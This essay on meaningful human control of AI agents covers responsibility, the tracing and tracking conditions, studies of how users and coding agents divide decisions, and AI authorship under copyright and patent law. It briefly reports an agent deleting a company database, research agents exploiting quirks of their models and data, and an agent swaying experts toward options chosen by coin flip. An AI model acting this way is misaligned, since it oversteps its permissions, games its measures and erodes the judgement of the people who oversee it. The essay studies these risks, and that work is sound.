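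Organisations can also fill a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person close to the machine takes the blame for something she had little power over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Crootof's "human rubber stamp" is in this position.

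Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how this can happen with partly automated cars. A manufacturer knows the limits of its car and of the people who drive it, but has drivers accept terms and conditions that make them responsible for everything. The drivers know they are responsible but badly overestimate what the car can do. After the 2016 crash, Tesla argued that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly. This was true, and the car had warned him several times. But he may not have had the training to supervise it, and the word "autopilot" probably encouraged him to overestimate it.

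The tracing condition guards against both mistakes, because a person can't satisfy it just by being named on a form. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and argues that Uber could not have met the condition just by declaring the test driver responsible. The driver would have needed suitable training and technology that made it feasible for her to act on her responsibility.

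### What an overseer needs

Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, is mainly about what a person understands. It is less explicit about what she can do. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues filled in more of the picture with four conditions for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does, or limit its effects.
- **Access to knowledge:** she can find out enough about the system and the situation to judge whether to step in.
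- **Self-control:** she is able to decide what to do and carry it through, which exhaustion or pressure may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** she means to do the job of overseeing, instead of merely getting through it.

Suppose a programmer receives three thousand lines of an agent's code at six on a Friday evening. Nothing is released without her approval, so she has causal power and, on paper, complete control. But she may lack the knowledge, since nobody reads that much code closely in an hour, and she is tired. If her bonus depends on releasing the code that night, her intentions may not fit the role either.

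*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that the way a machine presents information can bias its operator. Giving her all the information would take a long time, and organisations use such systems to avoid that delay. So beyond some point, an organisation can't improve her access to knowledge without giving up some speed.

### Attempts to make the account usable

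An engineer can't build "responsiveness to relevant human reasons" from that description alone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to bridge the distance in 2023 with four properties that designers can look for:

1. People have explicitly defined the situations in which the system may morally operate, and the system stays within them. They call this the moral operational design domain.
2. The people and the AI have suitable and compatible pictures of each other, the task and the setting.
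3. The people who are responsible have the ability and the authority to control the system, in proportion to their responsibility.
4. Each action of the AI has an explicit link to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The list is useful for analyzing the database deletion at PocketOS. The agent left its domain, the testing environment. It also treated deleting a storage volume as an acceptable fix, an understanding of the task that the company did not share. The properties are still quite abstract. They require a designer to match authority with responsibility but don't provide a way to measure either.

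Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, criticises the growing divergence between interpretations of the concept. He proposes common principles and a framework for any autonomous system. The framework breaks the system into its parts and arranges the people involved by how close they are to the technology. His review of weapons research shows why this could help, since one detailed military framework deals almost entirely with the operator, though many other people influence what a weapon does. Research on driving has gone further. Calvert and others developed a method that assesses how far each person connected with an automated car can exercise meaningful control, and produces a score.

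People can also exert control at different speeds. In the driving research, designers and regulators deliberately revise the system from a distance, while drivers improve their control through training and experience. An agent's user may well do both, learning from day to day what the agent is likely to misunderstand and occasionally rewriting its instructions.

A score for control makes comparison easier, but someone has to decide how much weight to give a well-informed designer relative to a badly informed driver. If the weights are arbitrary, so is the score, and a company could be tempted to raise its score instead of improving control.

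### Whose reasons count?

The original definition requires only that the reasons be human. A car may therefore be under meaningful human control even if it ignores its driver, as long as it follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as the legislators who set the speed limit. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who uses a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. They think that the weapon tracks her bad reasons and that she is plainly culpable.

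Veluwenkamp argues that this leaves an important ambiguity. A *motivating* reason is one that a person acts on, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. He thinks systems should track normative reasons, because those are the reasons that matter in the theories of responsibility the account rests on. A drug addict has plenty of motives, but we say she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons she has to stop.

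This has some merit, but it fits badly with the case of the commander. If tracking means responding to good reasons, her weapon fails the condition, and we would have to say that she lacked meaningful control over a deliberate war crime, even though most people would say she was in control.

Kozlovski raises a different difficulty. A self-driving car that responded only to good reasons might refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, which seems right, but it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino with his child's college fund. Many people would think the car shouldn't interfere in the second case. A moral operational design domain could keep the car off lawns, except in emergencies, and stop it from judging the passenger's choice of destination. But someone has to draw up that domain, and people would then disagree about what it should include.

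Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. This limits the account, though perhaps not seriously, since no definition of control could settle whether a research leader's agent should give more weight to her time or to her students' needs. The definition does make clear that somebody has to choose, and that the system will favour some people's reasons over others' even if nobody makes the choice explicitly.

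### Does tracking ask too much?

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to pick out one best option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, and that they aren't exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle the choice. He calls this **reasons underdetermination** and thinks it is very common. On his reading, a system that tracks reasons must identify them, weigh them and act on the result, which it can't do if the weighing gives no result. Assigning numbers to the reasons would produce an answer, but perhaps a spurious one. He imagines an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages, and thinks it absurd to suppose that a program could calculate the best punishment.

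The problem is serious for a system presented as finding the best answer, but it is less clear that it rules out tracking in the original sense. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons would also have allowed giving it to patient B. As long as the program would have changed its recommendation if A had been unsuitable, its behaviour still varies with the reasons as the conditionals require. But the doctor has no justification for choosing A *over B*, and Kozlovski is right that the doctor will struggle to answer for the decision without one.

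As one remedy, he considers having systems detect such cases and pass them to a person. This suits agents fairly well, because an agent can ask a question as easily as it can act. But if most choices are underdetermined, an agent that applied this strictly would ask about almost everything, including what to name its files. Someone would still have to decide which of these choices matter.

### Can a system track reasons with nobody in command?

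Suppose a charity's only administrator sets up an agent to answer letters and then leaves, and nobody takes over. The agent still protects donors' privacy and passes urgent cases to the right service, as the charity's members would want, so it tracks their reasons. On the original account, it is still outside meaningful human control because its actions don't trace back to anyone who now understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such systems to manipulated people, whose behaviour responds to reasons that are not their own.

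Human control matters even if the letters are good, because the charity's good luck depends on nothing changing. If the law on donors' data changed, the agent might go on as before, and no one would know that they ought to stop it. But Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, warn against overrating human control, and point out that a self-driving car can't get drunk. If less human control sometimes makes people safer, control can't be the only thing to aim for.

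Veluwenkamp notes that some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. If so, a system that tracks good reasons doesn't track any particular person's reasons. He imagines a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Its goal may be admirable, but if it kills someone unjustly, we can't tell from that goal who is responsible.

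Veluwenkamp sees three ways out. Defenders could reject moral theories of this kind, which is a lot to give up for a theory of control. They could have systems track people's actual motives, but then they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to identify the responsible person, which is the option he prefers. Baum and colleagues argue that the research leader's agent tracks reasons that apply to her because she is a supervisor, a colleague and a member of an institution, so they are her reasons even if their deeper basis is universal. They concede that this works only where somebody has such a role. Veluwenkamp's solution is simpler and covers more cases, including the weapon. It also fits the original account, which already used tracing to find a responsible person.

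### A ban in disguise?

Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) argues that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". They present control as a condition that autonomous systems could meet, but require a person to direct or supervise the system while it operates. By definition, a fully autonomous system can't meet this requirement. The objection would have mattered little to Article 36, which wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but it matters more to people who offer the concept as a standard for designing such systems.

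Wood argues instead that a commander can exercise control in advance. If she limits where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which targets, she can remain in control of it even if she can't call it back. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which a person offloads it, and thinks that weapons with suitable limits can extend it.

Like Wood, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that control requires a person to be nearby when the system acts. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander may not be able to judge everything she needs to: how the weapon compares with one that people operate, whether it can follow the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Wood assumes that everyone acts in good faith, but people acting in good faith can still misunderstand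 their equipment.

Wood disagrees with them more directly about tracking. He imagines an office thermostat that learns to keep him feeling as if the room were at 72°F (22°C). One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting there, and the cold may make him ill. The thermostat has not responded to a good moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood insists that the thermostat is still under his control and that he has simply forgotten his colleague.

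He is probably right about the thermostat, though defenders of tracking can reply that if a weapon can track the bad reasons of the commander who deploys it, a thermostat can track the incomplete reasons of the person who set it. But this reply weakens the condition so much that almost any machine that follows its instructions would meet it. The stronger version, which requires a response to all the relevant good reasons, would imply that an office thermostat is not under meaningful control whenever someone there is too cold.

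The two versions differ more for agents than for heating. A thermostat's owner knows it will make the room either warmer or cooler, so if he forgets his colleague, he has overlooked something specific. Wood's commander can likewise list her targets and set a time limit. The clinic manager could also have written a rule about cancelled appointments, but first she would have had to realise that an agent might build a cancellation page that left those slots closed.

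## Deciding what to build and deciding how to build it

The clinic manager whose cancellation page ignored the waiting list had nevertheless chosen which page to build and set the forty tests it had to pass. Many people who work with coding agents would say this is the right way to divide the work, with a person deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. If deciding what to build is enough for control, she can leave hundreds of small choices to the agent and still direct the result.

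### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured this division in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution decisions, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions are about how to do it, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

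On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions.

Claude took more actions between instructions when it made more of the decisions. A typical session has about four turns. In each turn, the user writes an instruction and Claude responds with a series of actions, around ten on average and occasionally more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

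A model also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, from novice to expert. This rating has little to do with programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong. Anthropic called a session a verified success if the user achieved what they set out to do and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28 to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of other users'.

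Experts did better without supervising more closely. An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. So the number of steps an agent takes on its own is a poor guide to how much control its user has lost, because an expert may have said more about what she wants.

These figures are rough. They all depend on a model's reading of transcripts, which may be too long and complex for people to check that reading reliably. The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it says is a substantial share of activity and where people presumably make fewer of the decisions. It also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The company was studying its own product and had an interest in finding that customers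 remain in charge.

### Does the choice of what to build fix the result?

Anthropic's finding suggests a simple argument about control:

1. People decide what the agent builds.
2. The decision about what to build fixes the result.
3. So people direct the result.

The study at least roughly supports the first premise, since the agent still made about 30% of the planning decisions. It provides no evidence for the second premise, and a slightly larger job at the clinic gives some reason to doubt it.

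Suppose the manager now asks for a whole booking system. Patients should be able to choose a doctor and a free time, get a confirmation and cancel online, and the job is done when all of this works on a phone. She has made every planning decision. While writing the code, the agent decides three things that she didn't mention.

Two patients will sometimes want the same slot at once. The agent gives it to whoever presses "confirm" first, which is the easiest rule to program. A patient who types slowly or uses a screen reader can fill in the whole form and then lose the appointment. The agent could instead hold the slot for ten minutes after a patient selects it.

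The agent also writes no code for deleting old bookings, so the system keeps them forever. Ten years later, anyone who breaks into it can find out who saw the clinic's addiction specialist. But deleting every booking after a month would have left the clinic with no record to check when a patient complained about an appointment from months earlier.

Finally, the agent shows each cancellation, with the reason the patient typed, in a calendar that all the staff share. One of the receptionists is married to a patient's brother.

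By the study's definitions, all three look like execution decisions because they concern what code to write, but they also determine who gets an appointment and who can find out about it. Another clinic could make the same request and get a system that treated its patients quite differently.

The study's measure would hardly reflect this, because it counts every decision equally. Suppose the session contained forty execution decisions and the manager made eight of them, which matches the average share of 20%. If she had also settled the three matters above, she would have had far more control over how the clinic treats people, but her share would have risen only to 27.5%, the same as if she had chosen the names of three files instead.

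### The same choice can be a "what" or a "how"

A defender of the argument could reply that these were planning decisions the manager neglected to make. If she had written that nobody should lose a slot while filling in the form, the ten-minute hold would have been part of what she asked for. This is true, but then the boundary between "what" and "how" depends on how much she happened to write.

Whether a decision is about what to build or how to build it also depends on who is asking, because people describe the same work at different levels of detail. The clinic's owners want fewer patients to go without care, and a booking system is a means to that end. For the manager, the booking system is the goal, and holding slots is a detail of how it works. For a programmer asked only to add the ten-minute hold, the hold is the goal, and where to store its expiry time is a detail.

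So the second premise is true only if the description covers everything the person cares about. A machining program comes close because it gives every position of the cutter, but a request in ordinary English rarely does.

The manager doesn't need to make all forty decisions. Most could have gone either way without affecting anyone, and she would have gained nothing by naming the files. A choice matters to her control if the options lead to results she has reason to care about, which is true of some choices about code and not of all choices about features.

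This may partly explain why expertise made such a difference in Anthropic's sessions. The accountant knows which details of a reconciliation script are really decisions about the accounts. A manager who had worked at the clinic's front desk would probably think of double bookings, but perhaps not of how long to keep the records.

She can also correct the system as she goes, as most users do. This works well for faults she can see. She might discover the double-booking rule by trying the system with a colleague, but if the system never deletes anything, nobody will notice until they check the database.

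### Writing more of it down

People who use agents heavily already try to close these gaps by writing longer instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to choose a project that would take a few months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI, with twenty minutes for each. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

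Participants also gave colleagues and the AI different kinds of guidance. They gave colleagues a goal, a reason to care about it and some paths they might explore, which Petridis et al. compare to handing over a compass. They gave the AI something more like railway tracks: templates for the output, lists of approved sources, and points at which it had to stop and ask. One designer told the AI to report every day on what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. A researcher planning a literature review made the AI wait for her to approve the search criteria before searching. Some participants also gave the AI explicit permission to explore, which nobody thought a colleague would need.

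The participants' main worry was that an AI would take a request literally and miss its purpose. One software engineer feared that an AI told only to "use a database" might choose Postgres, a sophisticated system that he would find very hard to maintain. He would expect a colleague to work out what the project needed and choose something simpler, such as Firebase. The choice of database is clearly a decision about how to build something, but it makes a large difference to the person who has to maintain the system.

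No AI carried out these briefs, so the study is evidence of what people expect from agents, not of what longer briefs achieve. The participants all came from one institution and were unusually experienced with AI. They were also thinking of models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may be better at working out what a person wants. But even a long brief covers only what its writer thought of, and the participants admitted that they often started without a clear idea of what they wanted.

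Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent should first do a miniature version of the whole job, because people find it easier to recognise a problem than to foresee one. In a test run with three invented patients, two of whom wanted the same slot, the clinic manager could have seen one of them lose the slot. The idea is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) want agents to reveal their sources, assumptions and methods as well as the finished work, so that people can intervene in how the work is done. They imagine a world in which coding agents produce only compiled programs, which people can't read, instead of source code. Programmers could still say what they wanted and test what they got, but Unger and Narayanan think programmers would find this world dystopian, because the agents would be replacing them instead of extending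 their abilities. A list of assumptions would also help the clinic manager. She could understand "Bookings are never deleted" and object to it, provided that the list was short enough for her to notice it.

### Does human direction improve the result?

The division of labour might still be a good one, even with a blurred boundary, if people's high-level instructions make enough difference. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, tested this in 20 experiments with 737 people. ("Vibe coding" means programming by telling an AI in ordinary language what you want.)

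The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in SVG, a language that describes images as code. An instructor looked at the target picture and the best attempt so far, then wrote an instruction, which OpenAI's GPT-5 turned into code. A selector then decided whether to keep the new picture or go back to the previous one. This went on for 15 rounds. A separate group of people rated how closely each picture resembled the target.

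After one round, pictures directed by people were about as good as those directed by GPT-5. After that, the pictures improved by 23% when people filled both roles but got worse when GPT-5 filled both. The human instructions averaged 18 words and were mostly about what to change, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the target in detail, down to the texture of the fur. GPT-5's pictures still failed to improve when Hu and colleagues limited its instructions to 10, 20 or 30 words, so length wasn't the cause.

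Hu and colleagues also split the two roles between people and the AI. The ratings for the last three rounds were as follows:

| Who instructs | Who selects | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | about 2.7 |
| Person | AI | 2.88 |
| AI | Person | 2.27 |
| AI | AI | about 1.7 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. So people could leave the selecting to the AI with little or no drop in the rating, but not the instructing. Sharing the instructing also worked poorly. When the AI gave the instructions in a random quarter of the rounds, the rating fell to 2.23, apparently because later human instructions couldn't fully repair the damage.

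This is good evidence that direction was the most valuable thing people contributed to these pictures, with these models. That may change, since Claude Opus 4.5, which Hu and colleagues also tried as an instructor, came closer to the human score than GPT-5 did, and much stronger models have appeared since. Also, everything that mattered in this task was visible in the picture, unlike the clinic's rule on old bookings.

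The experiment measured quality, not control. If a newer model gives better instructions than people do, getting an accurate giraffe won't require a person. But a person who has a particular giraffe in mind will still have to describe it.

### When the agent advises on the plan

People often ask an agent what to do instead of bringing it a plan, and their only part in the decision may then be agreeing to it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomised trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*.

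Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed a dataset with a coding agent and recommended a policy. The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. For each one, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The participants didn't know about the coin flips.

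They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's view also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

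None of these people necessarily made a mistake, since both options were defensible and accepting a competent adviser's argument is often sensible. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which might be due to chance. But the outcome of the four analytical decisions depended far more on a coin flip than on the experts' own judgement, so it is hard to say that the analysis tracked their reasons.

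This also weakens the argument's first premise. A model reading the transcripts of such sessions could easily credit the experts with the decisions, since they made the choices. Anthropic's 70% figure for planning may therefore include many decisions that people only approved.

### Who directs AI research?

Research is the hardest case for the division of labour, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of the work. If agents can also choose the questions, it isn't obvious what remains for a person to direct.

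Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, describes a company project in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as a share of the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The post calls this direction-setting "the only meaningful role a human played".

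When Anthropic tried the agents' most effective method on one of its full-scale models, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company suggests that the trial was too limited to settle much, but it also notes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they are given. The researchers had decided what to investigate and even how to score it, as the clinic manager had with her forty tests, but the method that scored very highly didn't carry over to the full-scale model.

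#### Can agents choose the questions?

People still seem to be better than AI models at choosing research questions, though the evidence is mixed and changing fast. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how often models agree with experienced researchers when comparing pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The human figure is that high partly because the researchers discussed their disagreements and the test includes only judgements they felt strongly about, so it covers the clearer cases.

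*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published but mostly fail to pick better questions. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 900 agents in 35 laboratories similarly produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance. However, Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses contending that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

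Anthropic also looked at smaller choices. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. So a model might give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion well before it could replace her.

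#### Is human review a bottleneck?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes human work as a limit on the speed of research. By the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, and human code review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

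Suppose writing code takes 80% of a project's time and reviewing it takes 20%. If writing becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 3.3 times faster, and reviewing takes two-thirds of the remaining time. Even if writing took no time, the project would be only five times faster. The company then has a strong incentive to cut the reviewing. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

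Supporters of a proposed field called human-guided agentic research object to calling people a "bottleneck", because bottlenecks are generally things to get rid of. They also object to making people reviewers, since someone who sees only the finished work can't steer it. Steering matters most when research has no fixed end point. A person can check whether agents have made a program faster by timing it, but agents trying to find out why a result looks odd may follow dozens of lines of inquiry at once. An early mistake can then spoil everything that builds on it, and the final report may not mention promising lines that nobody followed. The supporters want researchers to study how to record what agents did, how to present it so that a person can follow it, and at which points that person should choose what to pursue.

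Critics warn that tools designed around the weaknesses of current agents will soon be obsolete, which is a fair concern. They also argue that agents with good judgement and honest reports wouldn't need special tools. This is less convincing, because even an excellent and honest researcher can go in a direction that her laboratory doesn't want, which is one reason laboratories have directors. A laboratory that keeps people involved may also fall behind one that doesn't. Amdahl's law can show how much human review slows the work, but whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the review is for.

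The two sides disagree less than the word "bottleneck" suggests. Anthropic thinks the most likely future, on present evidence, is one in which people still set the directions and judge the results. It also says it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, so that society and safety research can keep up.

#### What is left for people to decide

Most of this debate assumes that people should direct research for as long as they are better at it. Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, proposes a test that would still apply if AI were better. Mohseni argues that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, in the service of human ends. Scientists may therefore delegate a task to AI if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and if accountable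 people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Mohseni's first condition also covers much of how the work is done, because scientists can't defend a result without knowing how it was obtained. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, makes the same point about data analysis. A researcher who hands an analysis to an agent needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether she can reproduce the results.

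People can meet the second condition without thinking of every question themselves. Agents could draw up a list of forty, and a research director could choose from it, as she might choose among her staff's proposals. For her choice to be more than a formality, she would need her own reasons for preferring one question to another and some idea of what the list left out. The randomised trial suggests that this is difficult, since experts often gave up positions they had already taken when the agent argued for the other side.

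An agent may well become better than the director at predicting which of the forty questions will have an interesting answer. But suppose one question concerns a rare disease that ruins a few hundred lives, and another concerns a mild disease that bothers millions of people. Predicting the results can't settle which question deserves the money, and the director will have to answer to the patients whose disease she doesn't fund.

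## Whether giving instructions makes a person the author or inventor

Courts had to distinguish having an idea from carrying it out long before AI agents existed, because copyright belongs to authors and patents belong to inventors. Users of coding agents make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to the agent. If a client did the same with a painter, US copyright law would normally treat the painter as the author. Under patent law, however, someone who plans an invention in enough detail can be its inventor even if someone else carries out the plan.

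### The photographer and the client

In 1884 the US Supreme Court ruled that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde. A printing company that had copied the portrait argued that a photograph has no author because a machine produces it. The court found that the picture owed its origin to Sarony, who had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and drawn out the facial expression he wanted. The U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) takes from this case the general rule that people can use a machine and keep their copyright, as long as enough of the expression in the result is theirs.

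A client who commissions a work has a weaker claim to authorship. In a dispute between a charity and a sculptor in the 1980s, an appeals court held that commissioning a sculpture and giving detailed directions did not make the charity an author. The charity had contributed ideas, and copyright protects only the particular way someone expresses an idea. But another court held that a client who had told a printer exactly how to rescale and reletter a set of maps was the author, because the printer's part was "rote or mechanical transcription".

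### Why prompts are not enough

The Copyright Office concluded that people who prompt current AI systems are more like the charity than like Sarony. To illustrate this, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat with glasses, wearing a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long list of terms for lighting and style. The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system supplied them, along with a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

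Many people revise their prompts dozens or hundreds of times, but the U.S. Copyright Office doesn't think this gives them authorship of the output. One group told the Office that revising prompts is no different from reworking a painting until it looks right. The Office instead agreed with the Authors Guild, which compared it to spinning a roulette wheel, and the law professor Daniel Gervais, who compared it to walking into a gallery in search of a picture of an elephant at sunset and finding one. In the Office's view, each new prompt produces another chance result, and the user ends up accepting the system's interpretation. The effort makes no difference, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright.

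The Copyright Office accepts that an author can leave some things to chance. Jackson Pollock couldn't control exactly where his paint landed, but he chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his arm. Some scholars, including Pamela Samuelson, think a sufficiently detailed prompt can give a user as much control, and the Office accepts that future systems might give users enough control to count as authors.

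The report's reasoning is most convincing for systems that make a whole new picture each time. If an artist can ask for a longer left sleeve and get the same picture with only that change, she is no longer leaving the sleeve to chance. The report already says that similar tools, which regenerate a chosen region of an image, may give the user enough control, depending on the case.

People can also earn a copyright in other ways:

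- **Supplying their own work.** The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an AI system a drawing of a masked face with roses. The outline, stems and leaves were still visible in the result, and the Office registered those parts but not the realistic lighting or skin.
- **Modifying the output.** The copyright covers what the person changed, not the material underneath.
- **Selecting and arranging.** A comic book of AI-generated pictures earned protection for its human-written text and for the choice and layout of the pictures, but not for the pictures themselves. Combining only two or three elements is usually too little.

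### Thaler and Allen

Two lawsuits have tested these rules. One began after Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, partly because the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's death and passes some rights to the author's widow or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). So a machine can't be an author under US law. But because Thaler had said that he played no part in making the picture, the case didn't establish how much a person must contribute to be its author.

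Jason Allen's case bears more directly on whether giving instructions makes a person an author. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He entered at least 624 prompts, chose a picture, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The US Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the rest, but he refused and later sued.

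The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one. It adds that nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. He could only accept each picture or try again. A footnote excludes newer models that can edit a picture step by step in plain English, so even a clear win for the government might not settle much about current systems. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a running record of the case, lists no ruling. Its latest entry, from 20 January 2026, reports the government's request that the court uphold the refusal.

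### The patent test

A US patent goes to whoever conceived the invention, even if other people built it. Courts define conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in one's mind. In a 1994 dispute over the HIV drug AZT, the appeals court for patents explained that the inventor needs a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan. The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research. A company's scientists had thought of using AZT against HIV before government researchers tested it on the virus, and the court held that the company's scientists were the inventors in most of the patents. In a 1991 case about the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, knowing what the gene did and planning how to look for it didn't count as conceiving it.

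The US Patent and Trademark Office applied this test to AI in guidance from November 2025. Its 2024 guidance had used a test meant for joint inventors, which required a person to have contributed significantly. The new guidance drops that test where one person works with AI, because only people can be joint inventors. It treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceived the invention.

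Calling the AI an "instrument" means that it is not the inventor, but the user is the inventor only if she conceived the invention. If she had only a goal and the AI found the solution, there may be no inventor at all. In practice she may get the patent anyway, because the patent office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the actual inventors.

### A more generous court in Beijing

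In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who made a picture with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, was its author. Like the American courts, it assumed that an author must be human. But it found that his more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed that the picture reflected his own "intellectual achievements". The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, but Allen would probably have had a better chance in Beijing, where the court treated a long series of prompts as evidence of creative choice.

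### Meaningful control over creative work

The Beijing court may have been right about the man in its case, but the number of prompts is a poor guide to authorship. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) applies meaningful human control to creative work and argues that the amount of human involvement doesn't settle who the author is. Someone who enters hundreds of prompts may do little more than react to what the system offers, while someone who leaves all the drawing to the AI may still decide on the theme, the structure and what counts as good enough. Authorship depends on whether the person's reasons shaped the work as it developed, so having had the first idea or the final say isn't enough.

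The usual tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to human reasons, needs some adjustment here, because artists often find out what they want by making things. Cao therefore sets four conditions:

1. The creator's reasons can form and change during the work.
2. She can consider those changes and accept or reject them, though she needn't put them into words.
3. The changes make a difference to what happens next.
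4. She can refuse the system's default direction and start one that it didn't offer.

Someone must also understand what the AI did and be able to answer for the important choices. The third condition is meant to exclude reasons that people invent afterwards. If a novelist claims to care about her heroine's loneliness, but would have kept the same chapters whether she cared or not, that concern did not shape the book.

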